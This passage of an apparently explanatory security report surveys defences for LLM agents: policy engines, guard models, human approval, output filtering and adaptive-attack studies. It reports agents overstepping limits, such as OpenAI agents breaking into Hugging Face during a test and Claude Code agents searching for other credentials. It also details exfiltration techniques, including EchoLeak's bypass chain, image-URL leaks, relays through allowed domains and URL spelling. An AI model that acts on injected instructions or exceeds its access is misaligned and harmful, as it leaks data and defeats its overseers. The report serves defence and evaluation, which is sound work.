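Shi and colleagues obtained these figures by approving every expansion automatically, to represent a careless user. The solver's guarantee therefore did not contribute to the 1.0%, which mainly shows that the model wrote good policies. The first policy alone, with no updates, reduced attack success to 2.5%. The rate fell to zero when a person reviewed the first policy and every expansion, but the researchers assumed that this reviewer would always reject a malicious address. A real reviewer would at least have few decisions to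 make, since only 6% of updates were expansions.

The researchers also tried three attacks on the policy updates, again with automatic approval, and these raised the success rate only slightly. In its critique of Progent, the 2026 paper *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* warns that hostile tool results could lead the update mechanism to loosen its own restrictions. The solver addresses this objection only where someone reviews the expansions.

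An automatic narrowing can also help an attacker. The clerk's request to process today's invoices names no payee, so the first policy might allow payments to any account. After reading a malicious invoice, the model could restrict payments to the account printed on it. Because this narrows the policy, it would take effect without approval. Shi and colleagues let a company add fixed rules that generated policies can't override, and the accounts-payable agent would need rule 2 to be one of them.

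*ToolFence* (2026) ties policies more closely to the request. The model that writes its policy receives only the user's request and a reviewed list of tools, without the descriptions that outside toolmakers supply. If a user asks the agent to send £200 to a named person, the policy allows only a payment of that amount to that person. This works well when the request contains the important details. A request such as "process today's invoices" does not, so the software still has to get the payee and amount elsewhere and decide whether that source is reliable enough.

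### Guard models and agents that overstep

A guard model compares each proposed action with the user's request and blocks actions that don't fit. It can handle situations that nobody wrote a rule for, including harmful actions that no attacker suggested. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In August, METR, which evaluates AI models, reported that the agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the test's scorer worked. Authorisation therefore has to block harmful actions even when there is no injected text for a detector to find.

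Anthropic has recorded smaller cases of this kind among its own staff. In one example adapted from its incident log, a user told the agent to "cancel my job", and the agent tried to delete the job with the most similar name. In another, an agent that hit a login error began searching for other credentials. *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the guard Anthropic built in response to such behaviour and to users' habit of approving almost everything.

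Claude Code allows read-only actions and file edits inside the project folder without a check by the guard. For most other actions, the guard receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. Anthropic removes the agent's explanations so that the agent can't persuade the guard to make a bad decision, and removes tool results so that injected text can't reach the guard. A quick first stage gives a yes-or-no answer and is biased towards blocking. If it flags an action, a second stage reasons about the same material before deciding.

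| Test | First stage alone | Both stages |
|---|---|---|
| Harmless actions blocked, among 10,000 real tool calls by Anthropic staff | 8.5% | 0.4% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 52 real cases of overstepping | 6.6% | 17% |
| Harmful actions missed, among 1,000 artificial attempts to leak data | 1.8% | 5.7% |

The second stage removes most false alarms but lets more harmful actions through. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the guard identified the danger but wrongly treated the action as approved by the user. For example, a request to "clean up" code isn't permission to overwrite its history. The 17% miss rate is based on only 52 cases, so the true rate could be quite different, but these were real mistakes, unlike the artificial leaks.

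Hiding tool results from the guard prevents it from checking whether the accounts-payable agent took a payment's account number from the supplier's record or from the invoice. The proposed payment would fit the request to process invoices in either case. A policy engine with access to the supplier's record can compare the payment's account number with the one on record.

### Human approval

Software often leaves the hardest decisions to a person, who may stop reading the requests. Claude Code originally asked for approval before changing files or running commands. Anthropic first reported that users accepted 93% of these requests, and in August 2026 it put the figure at 97%. The high rate doesn't prove that users were careless, because most of the requests were probably harmless. But Anthropic also reported that 62% of users had either used the mode that skips permission checks or told Claude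 Code to stop asking about shell commands.

Anthropic then tested whether people notice a dangerous request. A research company hired 1,053 professional testers for a coding study without telling them which behaviour it was measuring. During each session, it replaced the text of one approval request with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. The testers refused 143 of these commands (13.6%), while the guard model blocked 937 of them (89%). Testers refused about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session, but only about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more other requests.

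The guard blocked 800 commands that a tester approved. Of the 116 commands that the guard allowed, testers refused only six and approved the other 110. Requiring a tester's approval as well as the guard's would have raised the share of commands blocked from 89.0% to 89.6%.

The testers worked in an artificial environment and had no projects of their own to lose, so developers may be more careful with their own files. The study also comes from a company that was about to make the guard its default. Even so, the gap is very large, and the decline over a session is consistent with approval fatigue. Anthropic's data from real use also favour the guard, but they are weaker evidence. Among sessions that its safety systems had already flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained serious harm the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the guard. Users chose their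 own mode, and those doing riskier work may have preferred manual approval.

Anthropic responded by asking users for approval less often. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (2026) introduced the guard as an optional preview on 24 March. The guard became the default for new sessions on most individual and team plans from 14 August, and in October the company announced the same change for most of its Claude apps. The guard returns control to the user after three blocked actions in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems.

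Willison, in *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, accepted that the guard is better than constant approval requests, but noted that it would still have allowed 11% of the dangerous commands. He asked for independent confirmation of Anthropic's claims about prompt injection. He doubted that any such guard could stop an agent from running a data-stealing helper program when a project's setup instructions tell it to, since running setup steps is a normal part of the job.

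His caution about the injection results is also reasonable because the commissioned test provides very little evidence of how much the guard adds. None of the 720 attacks succeeded with the guard on, but only 0.09% succeeded against Anthropic's latest models with it off.

Claude Code users reject 39% of the plans Claude presents before starting work, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections probably concern the plan's quality, not its safety, but users evidently read plans more closely. The company could therefore show the clerk one list of the day's payments, with any unusual payee or amount at the top, instead of asking about every tool call. If a supplier's account has changed, the approver should have to phone the supplier, because people can click a button without thinking.

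### Limiting combinations of access

A company can also decide in advance which kinds of access an agent may have at the same time. Willison, for example, advises against combining the "lethal trifecta" of private data, untrusted content and external communication. This limit covers only data theft, as he acknowledged in *Prompt injection* (2025).

Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) extends the idea. Until models can reliably detect and refuse injections, an agent should have no more than two of these properties in one session:

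- **A:** it processes untrustworthy input.
- **B:** it has access to sensitive systems or private data.
- **C:** it can change something or communicate externally.

If a task requires an agent to process untrusted input, access sensitive systems or private data, and change state or communicate externally, Meta wants a person or another reliable check to supervise the agent. An email assistant could avoid untrusted input by reading only messages from trusted senders, or avoid private data by running in a test environment with no real data. It could restrict external communication by writing only to trusted recipients or by having a person check each draft. An agent may also change its combination of these capabilities partway through a session. For example, it could research a question on the web and then permanently lose its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

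Willison welcomed the rule but objected to Meta's original diagram, which labelled every pair of properties "safe", because an agent that reads hostile text and can change things may do harm even without private data. Mick Ayzenberg, a security researcher at Meta, replied that B covers every sensitive system, so an agent without B can change only things that don't matter to the user's security. Meta then replaced "safe" with "lower risk". Ayzenberg's reply makes the rule consistent, but the company deploying the agent still has to recognise which systems are sensitive. For example, a supplier's contact record may seem unimportant, but an employee may phone the number in it to confirm a new bank account.

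Meta counts properties within a session and treats a session with a fresh context as a new start, but an agent that loads saved notes may bring untrusted text into the new session. February's session would have property A because of the false account number the agent saved in January, even if the agent read no email that day.

The accounts-payable agent has all three properties. It reads invoices from outsiders, has access to the company's bank and ledger, and makes payments. The rule therefore requires supervision, but if that means approving every payment, the company again relies on people who may have stopped reading. Meta itself warns that a user may blindly confirm a warning. In its email example, a list of trusted recipients can replace a check on every message. Similarly, the agent could pay accounts already in the supplier records without asking, as rule 2 of the invoice policy requires.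 Employees would then handle large payments and changes of account, which should be few enough for someone to make the phone call.

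## Releasing output

An agent can leak data without calling a tool. If the model adds an image to its summary of an invoice, the clerk's browser requests that image from a server, and the request can include part of the company's ledger. Action authorisation doesn't cover this, because the agent hasn't proposed an action. Other controls have to check the answer before it reaches a person or another program.

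### Ways out

The ledger could leave the accounts-payable agent by several routes.

| Exit | How the ledger leaves | What has to happen first |
|---|---|---|
| Text on the clerk's screen | The clerk copies it into a reply to the supplier | The clerk sends the reply |
| Link | The link's address contains the data | The clerk clicks |
| Image | The image's address contains the data | The clerk's program displays the answer |
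| Email | The agent sends the data to the attacker | Nothing more |
| Web request | The agent opens an address that contains the data | Nothing more |
| File | The agent saves the data in a folder shared with the supplier | The supplier opens the folder |
| Log | The software records the agent's context | Someone with access to the log reads it |
| Text passed to another program | Part of the text runs as a command | The program processes the text |

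Microsoft (2025) also describes covert channels. If an attacker can observe whether the agent calls a certain tool, an injected instruction can leak one bit by making the agent call it or not.

An image in the model's answer can send data to an attacker. Chat programs usually receive the answer as Markdown, a text format that marks headings, links and images with a few characters. Markdown gives only an image's address, so the program has to request the file from the server at that address. The address can also contain a path and a list of values, which the program sends with the request. An injected instruction can therefore make the model write an attacker's address with the supplier's balance at the end. The balance reaches the attacker's log as soon as the answer appears, and the server can return a single grey pixel that the clerk won't notice.

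A link leaks data in the same way, but usually only after someone clicks it. PromptArmor, a company that looks for flaws in AI products, points out that Slack and Telegram can make the click unnecessary because they request linked pages to build previews.

### EchoLeak

In January 2025, researchers at Aim Security reported a chain of flaws in Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant that answers employees' questions from their email, files and chats. An attacker could steal data from an employee's session by sending one email, which the employee did not have to open. Ravia (2025), in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*, describes how the attack got past each control:

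1. Copilot put outside email into the same context as internal files. A rule separating them would have stopped the attack here, but Copilot had none. The attackers' long email repeated its instructions under headings on common office topics, such as staff leave, so that many different questions would retrieve it.
2. Microsoft used a classifier to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The researchers phrased theirs as a request to the email's human recipient and never mentioned an AI, and the classifier let the email through.
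3. The instructions made the model write the most sensitive data in its context into an outside link. Copilot deleted such links from its answers, but the filter recognised only the Markdown form in which the address directly follows the link's text. Markdown also allows the address to appear elsewhere in the document, and the filter missed that form.
4. The filter had the same gap for images, which removed the need for a click.
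5. Copilot's web page had a content security policy (CSP), a list of the servers from which the browser may load content. It blocked the attacker's server but allowed Microsoft's own services, including one in Teams that would fetch any address it received. The researchers pointed the image at Teams, and Teams passed the data on.

The email also asked its reader not to mention it, for compliance reasons, so Copilot left it out of the sources it normally cites.

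Microsoft fixed the flaw on its own servers, and *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025), a case study based on public material, dates the full fix to May 2025. Microsoft published its advisory on 11 June. The copy in exploitDog's *CVE-2025-32711* (2025) states that customers don't need to do anything and lists no exploitation. Microsoft rated the flaw's severity 9.3 out of 10, while the US National Vulnerability Database rated it 7.5, according to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026).

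Reddy and Gujral report that Microsoft now strips embedded images and the overlooked kind of link from incoming external content. They also mention reports of options to keep Copilot from using external messages in some contexts. Neither change would stop Teams from forwarding a request. Microsoft may have fixed that too, but the case study doesn't describe how.

### Removing links and images

Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack fails whatever the model outputs. The injection classifier was probabilistic. Link removal can be deterministic, but only if the filter catches everything that the program displaying the answer would treat as a link. It is safer to filter after that program has parsed the Markdown, because every form of link is then the same kind of element. The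 simplest option is to show addresses as plain text. Amazon fixed a leak in its Q assistant by no longer rendering links, according to *Trust No AI* (2024).

A company that needs images can load them through a proxy, a server that fetches them for the browser. The proxy has to refuse unapproved addresses, because otherwise it will forward stolen data as Teams did. Reddy and Gujral suggest a proxy that accepts only signed addresses that expire after a set time. This works only if trusted software chooses which addresses to sign, rather than signing every address the model writes.

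A browser's CSP also can't control requests sent from outside the browser. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* describes ShadowLeak, a 2025 attack on ChatGPT's Deep Research. Hidden text in an email made the agent find private data in the user's inbox and open a URL containing that data. OpenAI's servers sent the request, so the user's browser and their employer's monitoring software might not have recorded it. OpenAI fixed the flaw that August.

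### Allowed destinations that pass data on

A destination allowlist names the servers that a browser or agent may contact. An outsider can still collect data through an approved server, as with the Teams service in EchoLeak. PromptArmor's *Superhuman AI Exfiltrates Emails* and Willison describe four more cases.

| Product | Allowed destination | How an outsider could collect the data |
|---|---|---|
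| Superhuman Mail | Google Docs | The image's address submitted a response to the attacker's Google Form |
| Salesforce Agentforce | A Salesforce domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered the domain themselves |
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's own API | The agent uploaded files using the attacker's API key |
| Google Antigravity | webhook.site | The site lets anyone create an address and read what arrives there |

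In Superhuman, a request to summarise recent mail was enough to trigger the leak, and one answer sent out parts of more than 40 emails. PromptArmor reported the flaw on Friday 5 December 2025, and Superhuman disabled the vulnerable features the following Monday. PromptArmor's *Codex for Everything Exfiltrates Connected Data* describes the same Google Forms route in OpenAI's Codex. A company therefore has to check whether an outsider can read what arrives at each server on its list, even if the server's owner is reputable. The answer can change when a registration expires or the service adds a feature.

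Lists of trusted recipients have a similar weakness. Microsoft's Copilot Cowork normally asks for approval before it sends a message, but PromptArmor's *Microsoft Copilot Cowork Exfiltrates Files* found that it skipped this step for messages to its own user. Instructions in a poisoned skill made the agent send its user a Teams message containing outside images. The image addresses contained download links that worked without a login, so the attacker could fetch the files once the user opened the message. The attack worked in all five trials, which used one injection. That is too little evidence to establish a general success rate, but it shows that an email to the clerk needs the same image restrictions as an email to a stranger.

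### Exact addresses and slow leaks

OpenAI checks the whole address instead of the server's name. According to OpenAI's *Keeping your data safe when an AI agent clicks a link* (2026), a crawler with no access to users' conversations builds an index of addresses that are already public. An agent can open any address in the index automatically. For any other address, the software prompts the agent to try a different site or warns the user. An address the model has just built from the ledger won't be in the index, so the agent can't open it unnoticed.

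The choice among public addresses can still carry information. Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper* describes how an attacker can assign each letter and digit to a different indexed page, and have the agent visit the pages that spell out a secret. With *m* pages, the number of requests *n* needed to transmit one of *S* possible secrets satisfies

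$$m^n \geq S$$

An eight-digit account number has 100 million possible values. It takes six requests with 36 pages, or three with 1,000.

Embrace The Red suggests preventing the agent from visiting the same address twice in a session. This makes the attack harder, but an attacker with 80 pages, ten for each position in the number, could still get all eight digits without a repeat. Limiting the number of requests protects better. With three requests and 1,000 pages, the attacker can get at most six arbitrary letters out per task, not counting any information in the timing. That is too little to leak a ledger, but enough to leak an account number.

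Claude's web-fetching tool had a related gap until July 2026. It could open only addresses typed by the user, returned by a search, or found on a page it had already fetched. Willison describes how Ayush Paul built a site whose pages linked to further pages, one for each letter, and got Claude to spell out the user's name, home city and employer by following the links. Anthropic removed the tool's ability to follow links on fetched pages.

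### Searching output for secrets

Data-loss filters scan for sensitive content, regardless of its destination. AWS's *Secure agent inputs and outputs* recommends running them on answers to users, messages between agents, memory writes and audit logs, and masking or blocking what they find. Logs are easy to overlook. A company could mask an account number on a clerk's screen but still store it in a log that hundreds of employees can read.

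Pattern matching works best on data with a fixed format. An international bank account number (IBAN), for example, contains check digits. The filter moves the first four characters to the end, converts letters to numbers and divides by 97, and a valid number leaves a remainder of 1. Only about one random string in 97 passes, so the test removes most false matches. Passwords and access keys often have no such check. Some have a recognisable prefix, and a filter can look for others by their randomness, using the entropy of their characters:

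$$H=-\sum_i p_i\log_2 p_i$$

Here *pᵢ* is the share of the string that is character *i*. Long random strings in Base64 approach 6 bits per character, compared with a little over 4 for the letters in ordinary English. Reddy and Gujral recommend flagging bursts of high-entropy text, which may be encoded data. But hexadecimal encoding uses only 16 symbols and can't exceed 4 bits per character, so a threshold set to catch Base64 would miss it.

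Encoding also defeats ordinary pattern matching, because the encoded account number no longer matches the pattern. A filter can decode common formats before it searches, but an attacker can ask for an unusual one or have the model write the digits as words. A classifier that judges the meaning of a response can catch some of these cases and some paraphrased secrets. It also raises false alarms, as the detectors for incoming content do. AWS warns that overly broad filters erode users' trust and lead teams to weaken or disable the filters.

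Whether to release output often depends on the recipient. When the accounts-payable agent confirms a payment with a supplier, it may need to include that supplier's account number, but emailing the same number to another supplier would be a leak. Besides the text, the filter therefore needs either the recipient's identity and the supplier's record or secrecy labels that stay attached to the data.

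### Output that another program runs

An attacker may also want the output to run as code. Suppose a supplier puts web-page code in the company name on an invoice, and the agent copies the name into an internal payments page. If the page inserts the name without escaping it, the code runs in the finance manager's browser with the manager's access. Escaping replaces characters that have a special meaning in web-page code, such as the angle bracket that opens a tag, with equivalents that the browser only displays.

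The right way to make output safe depends on the program that receives it. A database needs parameterised queries, and a command line needs each value as a separate argument. A spreadsheet may treat a cell that begins with an equals sign as a formula. The software should therefore escape text just before it is used, when the destination is known. Escaping everything would break formatted pages, so for those a sanitiser should allow a short list of harmless elements and delete the rest.

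These are old problems with reliable fixes, and they apply to any untrusted text. Developers may overlook them because the text comes from their own company's agent. In a record republished by GCVE, Microsoft classes the EchoLeak flaw as a failure to neutralise output before another component uses it. No equivalent fix exists when the next program is another language model.

### Streaming

Chat programs usually stream an answer, showing each word as the model generates it. A filter that needs the whole answer then has to hold it back, as the Bifrost gateway does, or judge it in parts. One method checks a moving window. The software holds back the most recent *W* tokens, checks them together, releases the oldest *s* and repeats. A secret is certain to fall entirely within one window only if its length *L* satisfies

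$$L \leq W-s+1$$

Suppose a model writes 600 tokens at 50 per second and each check takes 0.2 seconds. The table compares holding the full answer with using a 50-token window that moves 25 tokens at a time.

| | Hold the full answer | Moving window |
|---|---|---|
| Delay before the first words appear | 12.2 seconds | 1.2 seconds |
| Number of checks | 1 | 23 |
| Text already shown if the first alarm comes at token 400 | None | 350 tokens |
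| Longest secret certain to fall within one check | The full answer | 26 tokens |

The window is long enough for most account numbers but too short for a confidential memo that the model summarises over several paragraphs, where no single passage may look sensitive. More checks also raise the chance of a false alarm. A larger window improves detection but brings back the delay.

Some programs could show text immediately and withdraw it if a later check fails. Withdrawing the text may limit what a person reads, but it can't undo an image request the browser has already sent.

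SearchLeak, an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot's enterprise search, also exploited timing. The data-security company Varonis disclosed it in *SearchLeak* (2026). The victim had to click a link to a genuine microsoft.com address, and text in the address became Copilot's prompt. The Next Web's *A single click on a Microsoft link could have drained your inbox* reports that the attack then combined a race condition in the HTML sanitiser with a flaw that made Bing's servers send requests for the attacker. trackr.live's *The Model Writes the URL That Leaks Your Data* attributes the race to streaming. In such a race, the browser can act on an image before the sanitiser has made it harmless.

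The attack could expose emails, files and sign-in codes. *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* (The Hacker News, 2026) reports that Microsoft rated it critical, despite a severity score of 6.5, and has since mitigated it. Bing's domain was already on the list of allowed image sources that Ravia published in the EchoLeak disclosure a year earlier.

Streaming is useful only when someone is waiting to read the text. Nobody watches the accounts-payable agent write an email or a payment file, so the software can hold those until it has checked them in full. In the clerk's chat window, it can stream the words as plain text and add links and images only after checking the whole answer.

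## Testing the controls, alone and together

Most of the controls described so far did well in at least one published test. Those tests usually ran prewritten attacks against one control at a time. A criminal trying to steal a supplier's payment can rewrite the invoice after each failure, and the company probably runs several controls at once. Researchers have now tested many defences against attackers who adapt, but have rarely tested defences in combination.

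### Twelve defences against adaptive attackers

Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) attacked twelve published defences in *The Attacker Moves Second*. Three of the defences change the prompt, three train the model, four add a detector, and two rely on a secret that the attacker isn't supposed to know. Most were originally reported to have attack success rates near zero, but the paper's attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the twelve. The team includes researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, and the paper was published at the USENIX Security conference in 2026.

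Each attack repeats the same cycle. The attacker proposes some text, scores the defended system's response, keeps the most promising texts and uses them to write the next ones. The researchers did this in four ways:

- A gradient attack uses the model's internal numbers to estimate which changes to the text would help. The researchers consider this unreliable for language models and used it on only one defence.
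- A reinforcement-learning attack trains another language model as the attacker. That model gets five tries per session, with a score after each, and training makes it produce more of what scored well.
- A search attack keeps a pool of candidate texts. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes eight new versions at a time from earlier attempts and their results, and another model scores them from 1 to 10. The search stops after 800 queries at most.
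- More than 500 people competed for $20,000 in prizes. They submitted one text at a time and could watch the agent's reasoning and tool calls.

The table shows the search attack's results on 80 AgentDojo cases. The fixed attack is AgentDojo's standard template. All columns except the last are for an agent running Gemini 2.5 Pro, and the query counts exclude cases where the search never succeeded.

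| Defence | Fixed attack | Search attack | Median queries to succeed | Ordinary tasks completed | Search attack, GPT-5 Mini |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30% | 100% | 13 | 74% | 75% |
| Spotlighting | 28% | 99% | 14 | 75% | 47% |
| Repeated request | 21% | 95% | 14 | 73% | 69% |
| Protect AI's detector | 15% | 90% | 30 | 39% | 81% |
| Meta's PromptGuard | 26% | 94% | 21 | 72% | 75% |
| PIGuard | 0% | 71% | 46 | 39% | 49% |
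| Google's Model Armor | 28% | 90% | 22 | 59% | 56% |
| MELON | 0% | 89% | 20 | 58% | 71% |

Nasr and colleagues report that, against spotlighting and repeated requests, the fixed attack succeeded as little as 1% of the time and the search more than 95%. The 1% was measured on Meta-SecAlign with spotlighting added. That model was already trained to resist injections, and the fixed attack succeeded against it only 5% of the time without spotlighting. On Gemini 2.5 Pro, spotlighting hardly reduced even the fixed attack's success, so the search had little defence to overcome.

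Of the four detectors, PIGuard stopped the most attacks, but with it the agent completed only 39% of its ordinary tasks. Protect AI's detector reduced task completion just as much and stopped far fewer attacks. Many of the successful injections read like routine office notes, such as a policy requiring a small extra step whenever someone reschedules a meeting. A detector strict enough to catch those would also flag many legitimate messages. The human competitors also got 123 injections past detectors in the strictest setting.

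MELON runs the agent twice. In the second run, it replaces the user's request with a harmless one to summarise what the tools returned. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the tools' output probably caused it, so MELON flags the call. The search got past MELON 76% of the time on Llama-3.3-70B without using any information about MELON's design. An attacker who knew the design wrote instructions that applied only when the agent was not summarising, and succeeded 95% of the time.

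Data Sentinel gives a model the suspicious text along with an instruction to repeat a secret key, and flags the text if the model fails to do so. The attackers found text that changed the model's task without stopping it from repeating the key. A model asked to judge a message's sentiment instead classified it as spam or normal. The model did the attackers' task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as with no defence.

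Training models to resist attacks worked no better. Attacks on StruQ succeeded in every case tested, usually by imitating a system message inside the data. Attacks on Meta-SecAlign succeeded 96% of the time, up from a reported 2%. The remaining two defences target jailbreaks. Attacks succeeded 100% of the time against Circuit Breakers, which trains the model, and up to 98% of the time against RPO, which adds an automatically optimised safety instruction to the prompt.

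GPT-5 Mini is the main exception to these high rates. The fixed attack never worked on it, and the search succeeded in only 47% of cases with spotlighting. Nasr and colleagues expect that a larger budget would raise these figures, but they did not test this.

People did better than the search. At least one person succeeded in each of the 29 scenarios that both attempted, while the search succeeded in 69%. The best individual who tried them all succeeded in 75%. The competition is less useful for measuring how much a defence helps, because each comparison used only one combination of user task and attacker's goal. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, for instance, 9.3% of submissions succeeded without PromptGuard and 23.8% with it. A detector is unlikely to make an agent easier to attack, so the difference probably reflects who took part and how much practice they had.

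Nasr and colleagues gave the attackers large budgets because they wanted to know whether anyone could break a defence, not how much effort it would take. The median successful search needed only 13 to 46 queries on Gemini 2.5 Pro, so the budget is a less serious limitation than the feedback the attackers received. The search received each detector's confidence score, and the competitors could watch the agent work. A stranger who emails an invoice to a company has neither advantage, although an attacker who buys the same product can practise on a private copy.

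The tests also left out AgentDojo's banking tasks and designs such as CaMeL, in which outside text can't change the agent's plan. The models date from 2025, and most of the results concern a single defence.

### Attackers who remember what failed

Newer models resist attacks better, but a test that allows only one attempt can greatly exaggerate their resistance. In *Adaptive Adversaries*, Jain, Hartmann and Li (2026) built 21 scenarios in which an attacker controls part of what a model reads, such as one answer in a vendor's security questionnaire. The attacker, also a language model, gets up to 15 attempts and sees each reply, while the defending model has no memory of earlier rounds. Code checks whether the reply broke the scenario's rule, for example by giving the vendor a high score. Three models played both roles in 945 battles.

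| Defending model | Attacks successful in round 1 | Attacks successful within 15 rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.0% | 7.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.0% | 9.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 1.0% | 16.8% |

Attack success was still rising at round 15, so more rounds would probably have produced more successful attacks. The figures also depend on the scoring. Jain and colleagues' ICML 2026 abstract gives a slightly higher range, 8.3% to 19.0%. A broader rule that counts forbidden text anywhere in the reply raises the number of successful attacks from 108 to 152.

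These totals could arise even if the attackers learned nothing from their failures, because a constant 0.55% chance of success per round would also produce 7.9% after 15 rounds. A separate experiment on three scenarios is better evidence of learning. Attackers who could see their earlier attempts and the replies won 13 of 36 battles, while attackers who could see neither won none of 36 with the same number of attempts.

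Memory also helped the defender. When the defending model could see the earlier rounds, attacks succeeded in 17 of 54 battles, compared with 31 of 54 when it could not. The accounts-payable agent may open each supplier's email in a new session, where it can't see earlier attempts. A gateway that counts suspicious messages from the same sender across sessions could restore some of the advantage of memory.

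The three models failed at different things. In the original battles, Claude Opus 4.6 revealed a previous user's secret in 9 of 15 cases, while each of the others did so once. Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted a forged change to a paper's review scores in 8 of 15, and the others never did. Both patterns recurred in larger follow-up tests.

A single control can also work against some attacks and not others. Jain and colleagues added an instruction to the prompt for the model to trust the main document over later additions that contradict it. Across six scenarios, successful attacks fell from 110 of 270 to 70 of 270. The forged review scores went from succeeding in 13 of 45 attempts to none, but leaks of the secret stayed at 18 of 45. In accounts payable, the instruction might stop a false notice of new bank details, but it would probably make the agent reject genuine notices too.

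The models in this benchmark had no tools and could not take real actions, and most combinations of scenario, attacker and defender were tested in only five battles. The increase over repeated rounds is therefore more informative than the exact rates or the ranking of models.

### Combining checks and repeating attempts

Suppose the company puts three checks in a row and each one misses 10% of attacks. An attack succeeds only if all three miss it. If *M*₁, *M*₂ and *M*₃ stand for a miss by each check, the probability is

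$$P(\text{all miss}) = P(M_1)\times P(M_2\mid M_1)\times P(M_3\mid M_1, M_2)$$

The second term is the share of attacks missed by the first check that the second also misses. If the checks fail independently, the second and third terms are both still 10%, and 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 0.1%, of attacks succeed. If all three checks fail on the same attacks, the second and third terms are both 1, and 10% of attacks succeed. If the second check instead misses 60% of what got past the first, and the third misses 80% of what got past both, 4.8% of attacks succeed. Out of 1,000 malicious invoices, the company would let through 1, 100 and 48 in these three cases, respectively.

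A vendor who multiplies the miss rates of three detectors assumes that their misses are independent. That is doubtful if all three are classifiers trained on similar public attacks, because an instruction phrased as an office routine could fool them all. An adaptive attacker makes shared misses more common by keeping only the texts that pass every check.

Controls built on different models may miss fewer of the same attacks. Jain and colleagues replayed the messages from 62 battles that the attacker had won. The messages worked again on the same model in 67.2% of trials, but on a different model in only 11.8%. A checker built on a different model from the agent's could therefore catch many attacks that fool the agent. However, the rate varied widely between models, and attacks developed against GPT-5.4 worked on Gemini in 26 of 36 trials. The pop-ups in AdaptiveVPI also worked well on models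 their attackers had not practised on. None of the attackers in the replay test had tried to fool two models at once.

However, independence increases false alarms. Three checks that each flag 1% of honest invoices will together block 1% if they all flag the same ones, but nearly 3% if they are independent.

The second calculation concerns repeated attempts. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p* and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in *n* attempts is

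$$1-(1-p)^n$$

For *p* = 1% and *n* = 100, this gives the 63% chance already mentioned for a hundred malicious invoices. If better controls reduce *p* to 0.1%, the chance over 100 attempts falls to 9.5%, and the attacker needs about 1,000 attempts, ten times as many, to get back to 63%.

Real attempts aren't independent either. Anthropic reported that 17.8% of first attempts succeeded against Claude Opus 4.6 when it was controlling a computer screen. After 200 attempts the success rate was 78.6%, a level that independent attempts would have reached after about eight. Repetition probably helped less than the formula predicts because some targets failed quickly while others blocked nearly every attack. Jain and colleagues' experiment showed that an attacker who learns from each reply can do better than the formula. A company should therefore treat the 63% as an illustration and look for tests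 that report the attacker's success rate after many adaptive attempts.

### Four layers in one agent

A direct test of layered protection would run several controls together on one agent. Lin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAFEHARNESS*, did this with a system that has four layers:

1. The input layer removes hidden characters, searches for known attack phrases and has a second model strip instructions from suspicious text. It also labels each piece of text with its source.
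2. The decision layer gives every proposed tool call a risk score from 0 to 1. It allows calls below 0.3, blocks those at 0.7 or above, and sends the rest to a judge model.
3. The execution layer sorts tools into five levels of risk, limits how often and for how long the agent may use each one, and checks that nobody has altered the tools' descriptions.
4. The recovery layer saves the agent's state every three steps. If the judge decides that an injection caused a call, this layer restores the last saved state and withdraws the riskiest tools. It gives back one level of access after five safe actions.

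An alarm in one layer can make another layer stricter. For example, if more than 30% of the last 20 actions involved a violation, the judge model also examines calls that the risk score would have allowed.

Lin and colleagues ran 200 tasks under five types of attack, using DeepSeek-V3.2 in three agent designs. They compared SafeHarness with a safety policy in the prompt, a filter on inputs and outputs, and a check modelled on LlamaFirewall, an open-source guardrail that looks for attack patterns and reviews the agent's reasoning. The table gives the reported attack success rates for the model's non-thinking mode.

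| Agent design | No protection | Policy in the prompt | Input and output filter | LlamaFirewall-style check | SafeHarness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 49.2% | 38.7% | 45.0% | 44.8% | 26.4% |
| Agent with a critic | 39.4% | 29.2% | 34.8% | 33.9% | 20.2% |
| Agent that saves skills in memory | 60.9% | 53.0% | 56.9% | 55.3% | 38.0% |

SafeHarness had the lowest attack success rate in every design and in the model's thinking mode, but between a fifth and two-fifths of attacks still succeeded. The policy in the prompt, which requires the fewest resources of these measures, worked better than either outside check.

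Unlike AgentDojo's, these attack success rates are the share of attacked tasks in which the agent did anything unsafe, so they appear to include harm that the attacker never asked for. The agent should refuse 63% of the benchmark's tasks, but it often failed to do so even without an attack. The unprotected single agent behaved unsafely in 47.7% of the tasks it attempted when nobody attacked it, and in 47.0% when an attacker added instructions to the task. That attack had no visible effect, yet its reported success rate was 43.5%. Much of the improvement in the table therefore comes from making the agent safer in general rather than more resistant to attacks.

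The layers' effect against an attacker is clearer in the agent with memory. When Lin and colleagues combined several kinds of attack, the agent's rate of unsafe behaviour rose from 51.0% to 83.1% without protection, and from 34.2% to 57.0% with SafeHarness. The combined attack added 32 percentage points without the layers and 23 with them, so the layers removed less than a third of its effect.

Lin and colleagues argue that an agent needs all four layers and that the links between them provide much of the benefit against combined attacks. They did not test SafeHarness with any layer or link removed, so neither claim has experimental support. A company could not tell from these results which layer to install first, or whether any layer adds nothing.

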